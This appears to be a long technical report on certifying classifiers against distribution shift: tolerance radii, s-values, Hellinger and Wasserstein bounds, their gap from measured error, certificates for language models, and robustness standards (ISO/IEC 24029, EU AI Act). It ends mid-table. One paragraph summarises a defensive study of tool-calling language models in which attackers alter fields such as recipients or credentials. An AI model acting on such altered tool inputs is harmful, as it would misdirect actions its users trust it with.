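A vendor selling in a new market may have no logs from customers' sites and no evidence for choosing a radius. The vendor can still report how large a shift the classifier would withstand and let each customer judge whether their site differs by more than that. The tester fixes the acceptable error rate, 5% in the running example, and solves for the tolerance radius, which is the radius at which the worst-case error rate reaches that limit.

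### Solving for the radius

For a limit y on the expected loss, the tolerance radius is the distance to the nearest distribution on which the model reaches the limit:

$$r^*(y)=\inf_Q\{\,d(Q,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ge y\,\}.$$

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this distance the stability of a system and measure it with the KL divergence. Its formula follows from the KL dual used earlier. The worst-case loss at radius r reaches y when λr + λ ln E[exp(ℓ/λ)] is at least y for every positive λ. Solving each of these inequalities for r and writing t for 1/λ gives

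$$r^*(y)=\sup_{t\ge 0}\big\{ty-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{t\ell}]\big\}.$$

For a rise from 1% to 5% error, the best t is about 1.65. The first term is 0.0825 and the logarithm is 0.0412, so the tolerance radius is about 0.041. As with the worst-case risk, an inexact search is conservative, because any other t gives a smaller radius, such as 0.033 at t = 1.

For the other distances, the tester sets the worst-case error rate to 5% in the earlier formulas and solves for the radius. The last column of the table shows how far the frequencies of two equally common classes could move apart within each radius in the second column.

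| Distance | Tolerance radius if p is exactly 1% | With the 1.18% limit on p | Class mix at the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.041 | 0.035 | 64/36 |
| Chi-squared | 0.162 | 0.125 | 70/30 |
| Hellinger | 0.089 | 0.082 | 62/38 |
| Total variation | 0.040 | 0.038 | 54/46 |
| Density ratio | 5.0 | 4.2 | any mix |

The third column allows for sampling error. Since the same limit on p applies to every radius, the tester can solve for the radius after seeing the test results and keep the full 95% confidence.

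The density ratio is the easiest of these to explain. Li and colleagues report its reciprocal, the smallest share of the population for which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. In the running example that share is 20%, or 24% after allowing for sampling error. Readers can compare it with the size of a group they care about. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the patients, so a guarantee for groups of 24% or more would not cover it.

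### Translating a radius into familiar shifts

A Hellinger radius of 0.089 means little to a customer. If only the mix of classes changes, a formula from Weber and colleagues gives the Hellinger distance directly from the old shares p and the new shares q:

$$H=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\big)^2}.$$

By this formula, a shift in the mix of two classes from 50/50 to about 62/38 gives a distance of 0.089. A rise in the share of night photographs from 10% to 19% gives the same distance, and so does a site where 1.6% of the photographs come from cameras that the test distribution lacks.

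These translations describe the size of the ball, not the shift that makes the classifier fail. By the same arithmetic as for the German speech system, an overall error rate of 1% can rise to at most 1.25% at a 62/38 site. The error rate reaches 5% at this radius only if every misread photograph becomes five times more common.

The translation can also make a shift look safe when it is not. Most customers would consider the slightly darker lens a smaller change than a move from 50/50 to 62/38, but the guarantee does not cover the darker lens.

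Solving for the named shift itself is more useful. In the running example, the 95% limits from the earlier test by group allow the share of night photographs to rise to 41%. A customer can compare this limit with camera logs, though it assumes that night photographs at the site are no harder to classify than those in the test set.

### Why rare large losses make the estimate hard

Estimating the tolerance radius for an error rate only requires counting mistakes, but for graded losses it requires the average of exp(tℓ), which a few large losses can dominate. Namkoong and colleagues estimate the radius by replacing the expectation in the formula with the average over the observed losses. Suppose the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the limit is 5. The true tolerance radius is 5 − 1 − ln 5, or 2.39. In a sample of 100 losses, there is about an even chance that none exceeds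 5. No reweighting of such a sample can raise its average to 5, so the estimated radius is infinite.

They prove how fast the estimate can improve for losses whose tails resemble a gamma distribution's, which include exponential losses. For these losses, the probability of a loss above x falls roughly like exp(−σx). Up to logarithmic factors, the error of the estimate shrinks like

$$n^{-\min(1/2,\ \alpha/(\sigma y))},$$

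where α is a shape parameter between 1/2 and 1. While σy is below 2α, this is the usual rate, and halving the error takes four times as much data. When σy is larger, exp(tℓ) can have infinite variance at the best t, and the rate is slower. With σy = 5 and α close to 1, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data. No other estimator has a better rate over the same class of distributions.

For a fixed limit, lighter tails make the tolerance radius harder to estimate, because the large losses that determine it occur less often. If the rate σ at which the tail falls is uncertain, no estimator's error can shrink faster than 1/ln n. The guarantees also contain unspecified constants, so a tester cannot use them to compute a lower confidence limit on the tolerance radius.

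The slow convergence rates don't apply to error rates because the loss is never more than 1, but the simple estimate gives any classifier that makes no test errors an infinite KL tolerance. After 100 tests without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 2.95%, which gives a tolerance radius of only 0.006.

### The s-value and shifts in chosen variables

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) applies the same reversal to statistical findings. If a study finds a positive treatment effect, the s-value is exp(−r*), where r* is the KL divergence of the smallest shift that would reduce the effect to zero. A value near 1 means a tiny shift could overturn the finding, and a value of 0 means no reweighting of the data could.

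Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets designed to have nearly the same fitted line, illustrates how the s-value differs from a p-value, which accounts only for sampling error. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value 0.002 in all four datasets, but the s-values are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0.

A directional s-value lets only the distribution of chosen variables E change. For a quantity Z whose average the shift must bring to zero, the formula uses the average of Z for each value of E:

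$$s_E=\inf_t\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid E]}\big].$$

In the running example, Z is the loss minus 0.05. If everything may shift, the s-value is 0.96. If only the time of day may shift, the share of night photographs has to reach 50%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.51 and an s-value of 0.60.

From experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but add that the threshold should depend on the expected shift. The 0.6 rule is a poor guide for low error rates, because with an unrestricted KL ball and a 5% error limit, a classifier would need a test error below about one in 1.4 million to keep its s-value at or below 0.6.

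Restricting the variables also addresses a more basic problem: for 0-1 loss and an unrestricted f-divergence ball, the tolerance radius depends only on the test error, as Hu and colleagues' argument implies. If the KL tolerance for a 5% limit is 0.041, a reader can work out that the test error is 1%, but learns nothing else about the classifier.

An experiment by Namkoong and colleagues shows the difference. They trained three models on 2015 survey data to predict whether people on low incomes had recently visited a doctor. They then estimated the smallest shift in ten chosen variables, such as employment and years of education, that would raise the error rate to 44%. For comparison, the third column gives the unrestricted tolerance, calculated from the test error.

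| Model | Test error | Unrestricted KL tolerance | KL tolerance for the ten variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.244 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 | 0.71 |

The unrestricted tolerance ranks the models in the same order as the test error, with LightGBM first. The restricted tolerance ranks LightGBM last, and LightGBM's performance did fall substantially on data from later years, while the other two models stayed stable. LightGBM had relied heavily on one of the ten variables, the number of home visits by health professionals, and its distribution changed greatly over time. However, the other two models performed about equally well in later years, although their estimated tolerances differed clearly. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

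The tester has to choose the variables well. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can help by calculating a separate tolerance for each feature. For two models that predict income, an indicator for American Indian people was among the five most sensitive features. One of the models was 72% accurate on the racial group it handled worst, compared with 82% overall.

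A guarantee that covers only chosen directions of shift is tighter, but it fails more easily when the shift is larger than expected. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), which carries causal findings from one environment to another, reports a test in which the intervals for a chosen direction were 7.6 to 17.2 times narrower than the general ones. But the real shift was larger than the radius, and the narrow intervals contained only 30% of the true values. The general intervals contained them only because they were so wide.

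### What an assessor can do with the number

The main argument for the tolerance radius is that it divides the work sensibly, with the customer or the standard setting the acceptable error, the developer calculating the radius, and an assessor who knows the site judging whether it is enough. Namkoong and colleagues argue that people can set a tolerable loss from experience but usually cannot reason about the size of distribution shifts. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) likewise calls such measures more intuitive than fixing the size of the ambiguity set.

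But the answer is on the scale that people find hard to reason about. An assessor given a KL tolerance of 0.041 still has to decide whether the site lies within it, which takes the same evidence about deployment as choosing a radius in advance. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which examines the use of language models in place of consumer panels, includes this step. It calculates how far the average response of consumers with the same features would have to shift to reverse a conclusion, then compares the result with a plausible maximum based on the observed shift in features, following Jin and colleagues. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) reports similar "breakeven" levels for treatment effects in a new population.

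Reporting the tolerance radius, the largest shift at which the model still meets its target, prevents a developer from looking at the results and then choosing a radius just small enough to pass. The developer can still choose a distance measure or set of variables that makes the model look more robust, so the assessor should agree on these with the developer before testing.

Ranking models by the shift they tolerate is easier than deciding whether to accept one, because it doesn't require knowing how large a shift is plausible. In a queueing simulation by Namkoong and colleagues, a scheduling policy learned by a neural network had the lowest average cost, but a simple rule had a higher KL tolerance, 0.236 against 0.225. The simple rule was also more robust under five simulated changes in arrival and service rates. *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* (2026) uses the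 same approach to compare ways of grouping data before deployment. In one comparison, splitting a cluster took a shift more than three times as large under one grouping as under the other, a difference that the usual measure of fit did not show.

However, the ranking can depend on the choice of distance. Suppose A is the classifier from the running example, and B misreads every foggy photograph and no others. If only the time of day and the weather may shift, A reaches 5% error when the share of night photographs rises from 10% in the test set to 50%, and B when the share of foggy ones rises from 0.5% to 5%. The density-ratio tolerance is 5 for A and 10 for B, so B ranks higher. The KL tolerance is 0.51 for A and 0.07 for B, so A ranks higher. A customer on a foggy coast should prefer A, and one in the far north, with its long winter nights, might prefer B. This is clear from the named shifts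 but not from the two radii, which seem to contradict each other.

Blanchet and colleagues found such a reversal on real data. Their measure assigns one penalty to moving inputs and another to reweighting them, then finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that raises the loss to the limit. They compared three versions of a neural network that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000. The version trained on adversarially altered examples was the most stable when the penalty for moving inputs was low, while the version trained to emphasize high-loss examples was the most stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. They found the same pattern on two other datasets. For neural networks, they compute the measure by gradient ascent, which can overstate stability.

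A tolerance radius also doesn't show how large the loss can get just beyond it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* studies an alternative that fixes a baseline loss and limits how fast the loss may rise above it as the distribution moves away. The fragility is the smallest rate that works for every distribution. With a baseline of 2% and KL divergence, the running example has a fragility of 0.78, so its error rate is at most 2% plus 0.78 times the divergence. This bound reaches 5% at a divergence of 0.038, slightly below the tolerance radius of 0.041. At a divergence of 0.1, the bound is 9.8%, while the exact worst case is 8.1%.

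## How close the bounds come to measured performance

The gap between a certificate and the error rate at a real site comes partly from a loose proof or a small test set, and partly because a real site is seldom the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. When researchers create the shift themselves, they know how far the data have moved, which helps them tell these two sources apart.

### Certificates for large networks

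Weber and colleagues certified four large models at 99% confidence: an EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, a BERT model on 2,000 Yelp reviews, and a DeBERTa model on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to classify the logical relation between two sentences. They plot upper and lower bounds on the loss against the Hellinger radius. For error rates, their bound is the exact worst case over the ball, so at each radius it depends only on the test error. EfficientNet-B7 misclassifies about 16% of ImageNet's validation images, so its bounds are in the last column below. The second column gives the share of photographs from untested cameras that would by itself produce each radius.

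| Hellinger radius | Share of unseen inputs | Worst case if test error is 1% | If 5% | If 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 27.6% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 25.4% | 36.9% | 55.4% |

These figures ignore sampling error. Weber and colleagues' allowance for it raises the 27.6% bound to 28.7% with 50,000 test images, the size of ImageNet's validation set. With 2,000 test cases, as in the Yelp experiment, the bound for a model with the same error rate would be 33.0%. So for small test sets, a good part of the gap between the bound and measured performance comes from this allowance.

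They also certify the AUC score, which is the probability that a two-class model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On ImageNet, they tested a ResNet-152 that separates water ouzels, a kind of bird, from stoves. If the images of each class may shift by a Hellinger distance of 0.1, the distribution of pairs, with one image from each class, may shift by 0.141, and an AUC of 0.99 is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.913. The bound is somewhat loose because the ball of radius 0.141 includes distributions in which the two images of a pair depend on each other, and independent draws from the two shifted classes cannot produce such distributions.

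### Shifts of known size

Weber and colleagues compared the certificate with measured errors by generating 100,000 random label distributions for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. They thinned out some classes, removed others, and added classes that the model had never seen. Every measured error lay within the bounds, but there was a clear gap between the two. One explanation they give is that random draws may miss the worst label distribution. Another is that the Hellinger ball contains many shifts that are not label shifts.

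To see the size of the second effect, suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate on ten equally common classes. A site that lacks one of the classes is at Hellinger distance 0.226, where the certificate is 27.1%. The error rate there is at most 5.6%, even if the missing class was the easiest. If instead a new class makes up a tenth of the inputs, the distance is the same and the error rate is 14.5%, because the classifier gets every example of the new class wrong. If all of the classifier's mistakes are in a single class, the worst possible mix of the ten known classes at that distance gives an error rate of 18%, so no label shift among them at that distance reaches the certificate, however many a researcher samples.

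Narrower sets close much of the gap between the bounds and measured performance. Kang and colleagues found their bounds tightest when only the shares of the subgroups could change. Najafi and colleagues bound the loss across a network of clients and prove that some shift in the set attains this bound as the number of clients and the data per client grow. In their experiments, a Wasserstein version of the bound also held for the share of clients whose loss exceeds a given level, a case their theorem does not cover.

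In the coloured-digit experiment, the bound is close to the measured error. Weber and colleagues mixed the original digits in varying proportions with colour-swapped ones, on which the classifier fails. If the classifier makes no errors on the original test digits and misreads every colour-swapped one, its error rate on a mixture with a share s of swapped digits is s. The certificate at that mixture's Hellinger distance is also s, apart from the allowance for sampling.

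This agreement shows that the bound can be attained, but the experiment nearly reproduces the worst case, because the classifier gets all of the new inputs wrong. If it misclassified only half of the swapped digits, its error rate at s = 10% would be 5%, while the certificate would still be 10%.

### Hellinger and Wasserstein bounds on the same shift

Comparing methods is difficult because their radii have different units. Weber and colleagues got round this with an artificial problem in which both distances have a formula. Points from two classes form two round clouds in the plane, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The shift moves every point by the same vector δ, so the order-2 Wasserstein distance is the length of δ, and the Hellinger distance is

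$$H=\sqrt{1-e^{-\|\delta\|^2/8}}.$$

They trained small networks and certified a smooth loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between predicted and true labels, which is at most 1. They compared their Hellinger bound with Sinha and colleagues' bound and with one based on the Lipschitz constant. Sinha and colleagues' bound quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both of these other bounds became looser as the networks got wider or deeper. The Hellinger bound hardly changed with network size, because it uses only the mean and variance of the loss.

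The first failure comes from the penalty γ per unit of transport cost, which must exceed a limit on how fast the loss gradient can change. Weber and colleagues calculate that limit layer by layer. Even if no layer amplifies changes in its input, the limit is about 0.5 plus 0.31 for each layer. With three layers it is 1.44, and the γr term in the bound reaches 1, the highest possible loss, at a shift of 0.83. With ten layers the limit is 3.65, and the bound is vacuous from a shift of 0.52.

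Part of the gap between the Wasserstein bounds and measured performance would remain even if the proofs were tight. In this problem, the best possible classifier checks which side of the vertical axis a point is on, and its error rate is 2.3%. Its exact worst-case error rates are easy to calculate, and the table compares them with its actual error rate when every point moves along the line joining the centres.

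| Shift | Hellinger distance | Actual error rate | Exact worst case, Hellinger ball | Exact worst case, order-2 Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 3.7% | 15.2% | 28.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.343 | 8.0% | 35.8% | 52.5% |

Both balls also contain non-uniform shifts. The worst-case shift in the Wasserstein ball moves the points nearest the decision boundary, so it raises error much more than a shift of the same size that moves every point equally. Even a tight Wasserstein certificate would therefore be several times the measured error, and higher than the Hellinger one.

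The Hellinger bound's advantage depends on how much the clouds overlap with their shifted copies. If the clouds were ten times narrower, the Hellinger distance for a shift of 0.5 would be 0.98 and the certified error bound 99.8%, although the classifier would make almost no mistakes. Photographs are more like the narrow clouds, since a slightly darker lens produces images that never occurred in testing. The experiment is good evidence that the smoothness-based bounds scale badly with network size, but weak evidence that Hellinger bounds are tighter in general.

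### Accuracy guaranteed by added noise

The noise method of Kumar and colleagues avoids the smoothness calculation. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110 networks. The guaranteed accuracy is the accuracy measured under noise minus an amount that depends only on the radius and the noise. The table gives this amount for the noise levels in their main comparison.

| Shift | Noise added in use | Deduction at distance 1 | Deduction at distance 2 |
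|---|---|---|---|
| Colour balance | Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | 4.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform between 0 and 12 | 8.3 points | 16.7 points |
| Hue | Any rotation, equally likely | 0 | 0 |

A colour distance of 1 is large because it corresponds to doubling the strength of one colour channel before rescaling. The deductions are small because the noise is extreme. With a standard deviation of 10, a typical noisy copy has one channel hundreds of times stronger relative to another than in the original. Kumar and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to handle this noise.

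For hue, the network trained on the full range of rotations has a certified accuracy of 87.9% at every radius. The guarantee for colour balance is also constant if the system picks the red, green or blue channel at random, rescales it, and sets the other two to zero, because this gives the same result whatever the original balance was. With this method, the best certified accuracy is 87.1% at every radius.

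In these two cases, the proof has no slack and the sampling allowance is about 0.3 points, so the certified accuracy is close to the measured accuracy of the randomized system. However, the randomized systems are less accurate than an ordinary classifier even before any shift occurs. A ResNet-110 trained in the usual way gets about 93% of CIFAR-10 images right, five or six points more than the systems with constant guarantees. A customer who needs an error rate below 5% could not use either system, even though the certificates are almost exact.

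Kumar and colleagues also compared the certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of ordinary networks on randomly transformed images. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without noise. For small shifts, it was reasonably close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with noise, and for hue the two almost matched. They point out that their transformations were random, and that a deliberate attack could lower the ordinary networks' accuracy further. They measured each shift by its average transformation size, which can overstate the Wasserstein distance, so the bounds may be tighter than they look.

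Under pixel distance, an attack on an undefended network changed only the images that needed the smallest changes to be misclassified. The network's accuracy fell far below the certified accuracy of the noise-trained system at the same average distance.

Another experiment is closer to the situation of a tester who has data from one distribution but cares about performance on another. In it, an attacker slightly alters published images so that networks trained on them fail on normal ones. Kumar and colleagues trained and validated their system on altered images, then used the validation accuracy to bound its accuracy on unaltered ones. With noise of 0.4, the bound subtracts about 10 points from the validation accuracy for each of the first few tenths of distance. Measured accuracy was similar on altered and unaltered images even when the alterations were large, so most of that deduction was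 slack. The noise again lowered accuracy substantially on both.

### Shifts that nobody designed

Natural shifts are harder to compare with certificates, because their distance from the test data is unknown. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* observes that existing robust bounds cover performance either without a shift or in the worst case over a set, not in the environment where the model will be used.

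A measured drop in accuracy gives a lower limit on the Hellinger distance, because by the two-outcome argument an error rate can rise from p to q only if the distance is large enough for the certificate at p to reach q. The table applies this to three drops described in earlier sections and gives the running example's certificate at the same radius.

| Natural or realistic shift | Error before | Error after | Smallest possible Hellinger distance | Running example's certificate there |
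|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-use classifiers, later satellite images | about 40% | about 48% | 0.057 | 3.2% |
| Best ImageNet model, rebuilt test set | 17% | 28% | 0.094 | 5.3% |
| Language model, new prompt template | 7.8% | 20.3% | 0.130 | 7.9% |

The running example tolerates a Hellinger distance of 0.089 before its certificate passes 5%. A shift at least as large as the one between the two ImageNet test sets would exceed that distance, even though the team that rebuilt the test set tried to avoid any shift. The 3.6-point accuracy drop that remained after Engstrom and colleagues corrected for matching bias requires a distance of only about 0.033.

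All these distances are minimums. The true distances may be several times larger, and the certificates at the true distances correspondingly weaker.

The kind of shift matters as much as its size. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is the common kind in computer vision, where people label the same image consistently. In tabular data, such as census or medical records, the relation between inputs and correct answers often changes because the tables leave out variables that affect the answer. The paper tested 7,650 shifts between places in three datasets on income, mobility and public health insurance. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which assembled a collection of shifts in tabular data, notes that researchers had paid them little attention, although tables are widely used in credit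 scoring and medical diagnosis.

The Wasserstein certificates of Kumar and colleagues and of Gokavarapu and colleagues assume that a shift changes the inputs but not the correct answers. Their bounds would not cover a typical change in tabular data at any radius, because such a change also affects the answers.

A Hellinger ball can include distributions in which the correct answers change, and its bound can be fairly close for these. Suppose that every input in the running example has a 10% chance of a different correct answer, because the answer depends on something the input does not show. The classifier still gives the old answer, so its error rate rises to about 11%. This shift has a Hellinger distance of 0.226, where the certificate is 16.8%. If the class mix changes by the same distance instead, the error may hardly rise. The same certificate can be 1.5 times the actual error or 17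 times, depending on what has changed.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how real prompts to language models vary. They took the English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models, and split them by month, user group and location. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one part of the data and evaluated them on another, in 192 combinations. Another language model judged each model's responses against those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the target period or came from the target group or place.

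The models trained on other data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group changed. In one example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons in month 7 and tied 15%. These loss rates are not error rates, and no certificate bounds them, but they measure the effect of ordinary changes in users at a large scale. Seegmiller and Preum also estimated the shifts with MAUVE, a similarity score for collections of text that approaches 0 as they diverge. It averaged 0.54 between prompts from different times and 0.05 between prompts from different places. MAUVE groups texts by their embeddings before comparing them, so it cannot give an upper bound on the distance between the full distributions.

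### Certificates for language models

A few certificates for language models do allow for a shift. *C-RAG* (2024) uses a Hellinger ball to bound the risk of models that retrieve documents before answering. With 15 retrieved examples, the bound rose linearly with the radius and remained non-trivial up to a radius of 0.2. The paper checked the bound by reweighting the test samples and calculating the exact distance. The measured risks stayed below the bound but close to it. However, these shifts contain only familiar prompts. If nothing else changes, a radius of 0.2 allows at most 7.8% of prompts to be unfamiliar.

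Certificates for single prompts can also be loose. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that at most 10% of the altered versions of a prompt will make the model fail. Prompts that passed had close to 100% accuracy on altered versions, so the guarantee held but was lower than the measured performance. Without extra training to reduce the models' biases, the method could certify the models only for some tasks and to a limited extent.

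The disadvantage of not knowing the shift is clearest in a simulation study by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), *Certify or Refuse*. They consider a system that must answer at least a fixed share of questions while keeping the errors among its answers below a limit. The inputs shift, and the density ratio has a known cap. They ran several methods on 1,024 simulated settings.

| What the method uses | Settings certified |
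|---|---|
| The exact density ratio | 583 |
| A density ratio estimated from data, for a pre-specified kind of shift | 8 |
| A distributionally robust baseline | 0 |

Neither of the first two methods certified a system that broke its limits. A simpler method that ignored the uncertainty in the estimates did so in hundreds of settings. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their certificate certified no settings. This suggests that a bound over all shifts up to a given size can be useless for a system with two requirements, even when most settings would pass if the shift were known. The baseline is only one robust method, and a differently shaped set might have certified some settings.

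Most recent guarantees for language models do not account for distribution shift, and they can fail when one occurs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies a method that sets a confidence threshold below which the model declines to answer. Of 716 configurations of models, datasets and confidence scores, the method could certify 51, 72 or 80 at risk limits below 20%, depending on the statistical bound. When the study applied thresholds from one dataset to another, the risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases.

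*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reordered medical and mathematics questions so that harder ones arrived together. With a risk limit of 5%, the standard method reached a risk of 5.4% on one mathematics sequence and 14.6% on another, and exceeded the limit in all ten runs on each. The paper's method, whose guarantee holds at every point in a sequence, stayed within the limit in all 16 tests. The tests covered four orderings of the medical questions at three risk limits each and four orderings of the mathematics questions at one limit.

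*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) extends such guarantees to a new distribution by adding the total variation distance between the old and new distributions to the original risk limit. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the risk with a particular set may exceed the bound. Lamb and colleagues require a recalculation after any change in the distribution. Once a labelled sample from the new distribution is available, this takes only one pass over it.

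All these comparisons concern average loss, and a tight bound on the average may be a poor guide to rare disasters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves this for the KL divergence and the order-1 Wasserstein distance. Its example takes exponentially distributed losses with mean 1 and raises a share 2/N of them by a large amount. When N is a million, the loss exceeded one time in a million can rise from 13.8 to at least 18.8, although the KL divergence is below 0.00002 and the Wasserstein distance below 0.00004. A certificate for average loss at either radius would barely differ from the ordinary test result.

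### Tests with the radius fixed in advance

The most useful evidence would come from a prospective test, in which a developer chooses the distance, radius and confidence level, publishes the certificate, and only then measures the model's error at new sites. No such test appears to have been published. In the experiments above, researchers either constructed a shift of known distance or measured a natural shift without setting a radius. Subbaswamy and colleagues came close in their hospital study, but they used the second hospital's own rate of test orders to set the size of the shift.

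*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) fixes thresholds in advance rather than a radius. It studies language models that call external tools, where an attacker may try to change a field such as the recipient or the login credentials. The study set the thresholds on one source of data and tested them, unchanged, on eight new conditions with different attacks and models. With a separate threshold for each kind of field, the system met its risk limits in every condition. The rate of compliance was 42.5 percentage points lower when all fields shared a single threshold. Fixed thresholds for each kind of field did as well as statistically calibrated ones, so the improvement came from separating the fields. The calibrated system also intervened unnecessarily 30.6% of the time under the shift.

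A prospective test of a radius would be harder to interpret, because the error rate at a new site can show that the radius was too small but not that it was large enough. If the running example's error rate at a site were 10%, the Hellinger distance would have to be at least 0.156, so a developer who had chosen 0.1 would know that the radius was too small. An error rate of 2% would prove very little, because the site might lie far outside the radius but differ in ways that don't hurt this classifier. To test the radius, the developer would have to run several classifiers with different weaknesses at the same sites, or choose a set of distributions defined by quantities that the sites can measure, such as the share of photographs taken at night or with untested cameras.

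## What a standards conformity claim would need

A conformity claim states that a product meets the specified requirements of a standard, and an assessor can check it. A vendor may want to use a certificate to support a claim that the classifier meets a robustness standard. Whether the certificate can do so depends on what the standard requires and on whether two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

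### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The main international series on the subject is ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of the available techniques. Part 2, published in August 2023 (ISO, 2023), covers formal methods, mathematical techniques that can prove a property of a network. A formal analysis ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

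Part 2 defines a network's domain as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. In its example of a face-capture system, one attribute is that faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels. Such a domain specifies which inputs may occur but not how often. In the running example, the test set and the site therefore have the same domain, even though night photographs make up a tenth of the test set and half of the photographs at the site.

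Most properties that developers verify are local. For example, they may prove that a model gives a photograph of a car the same label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. ISO warns that such a guarantee does not extend to other photographs. A tester can combine many local proofs into a bound over a Wasserstein ball, as an earlier section described, but this requires a representative test set.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO circulated it in December 2025, records that voting closed on 28 April 2026, and still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The text may therefore change, and nobody can yet claim conformity to a published version.

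Under the December draft, an organisation must define and document the intended domain of use. It must also state whether it is assessing robustness inside that domain (for instance, to background noise) or outside it (for instance, to a dialect the system was not designed for). The first step is to specify the perturbations the system should withstand. The draft recommends a formal description of their type, variability and intensity, with a justification.

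The organisation must then set thresholds and justify them in its documentation. One of the draft's methods measures the performance drop, which is the difference between performance under expected and unexpected conditions. The system counts as robust if the measured drop is below a threshold fixed before the assessment. The developer should base this threshold on the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice, but the draft gives no formula.

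This rule, as written, makes no allowance for sampling error. Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points, the classifier errs on 1% of ordinary photographs, and the developer tests it on 100 foggy ones. If it makes four errors, the measured drop is 3 points and it passes. The 95% upper confidence limit for four errors in 100 is 8.9%, so the true drop could be nearly 8 points.

Datasets must be representative of the robustness property being assessed. Testers may divide the domain into regions, but they must justify the division, ensure it does not skew the evaluation, and compare the results for each region with that region's own threshold. They must test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. After deployment, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and check the system against the original thresholds, more often for riskier applications.

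The draft defines distribution-shift robustness as a statistical measure of how well a model generalises to data from a distribution different from that of its training data. A certificate instead measures distance from the test distribution, which may differ from the training distribution. The draft is also somewhat ambiguous about whether distribution shift is in-domain. It classes conditions in which familiar data are distributed differently as outside the domain, such as a change from a 50/50 to an 80/20 mix of speakers, but it discusses distribution-shift robustness under in-domain assessment. Two assessors could therefore reasonably classify the night site differently.

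The draft does not mention ambiguity sets or worst-case bounds over distributions in its text or bibliography. The closest method it covers is statistical reliability engineering, which estimates the probability that a network violates a robustness property and compares it with a critical value fixed in advance. The draft calls such methods "not sound" because sampling can miss failures that a proof would rule out. A distributionally robust certificate falls between Parts 2 and 3 because it applies a mathematical proof to an error rate measured on a sample.

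### European law and its unfinished standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. The article gives no numerical limit or test method.

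These rules were originally due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation adopted in 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

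Under the Act's presumption of conformity, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the relevant legal requirements if it conforms to a corresponding harmonised standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, and the rest were still in development.

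Accuracy and robustness belong to a series called prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". Its numbering changed during 2026, which makes older references to it misleading. In ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue whose last recorded stage dates from May 2026, Part 2 is "Accuracy and robustness". By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed only three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The project pages for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body, show the new arrangement:

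| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
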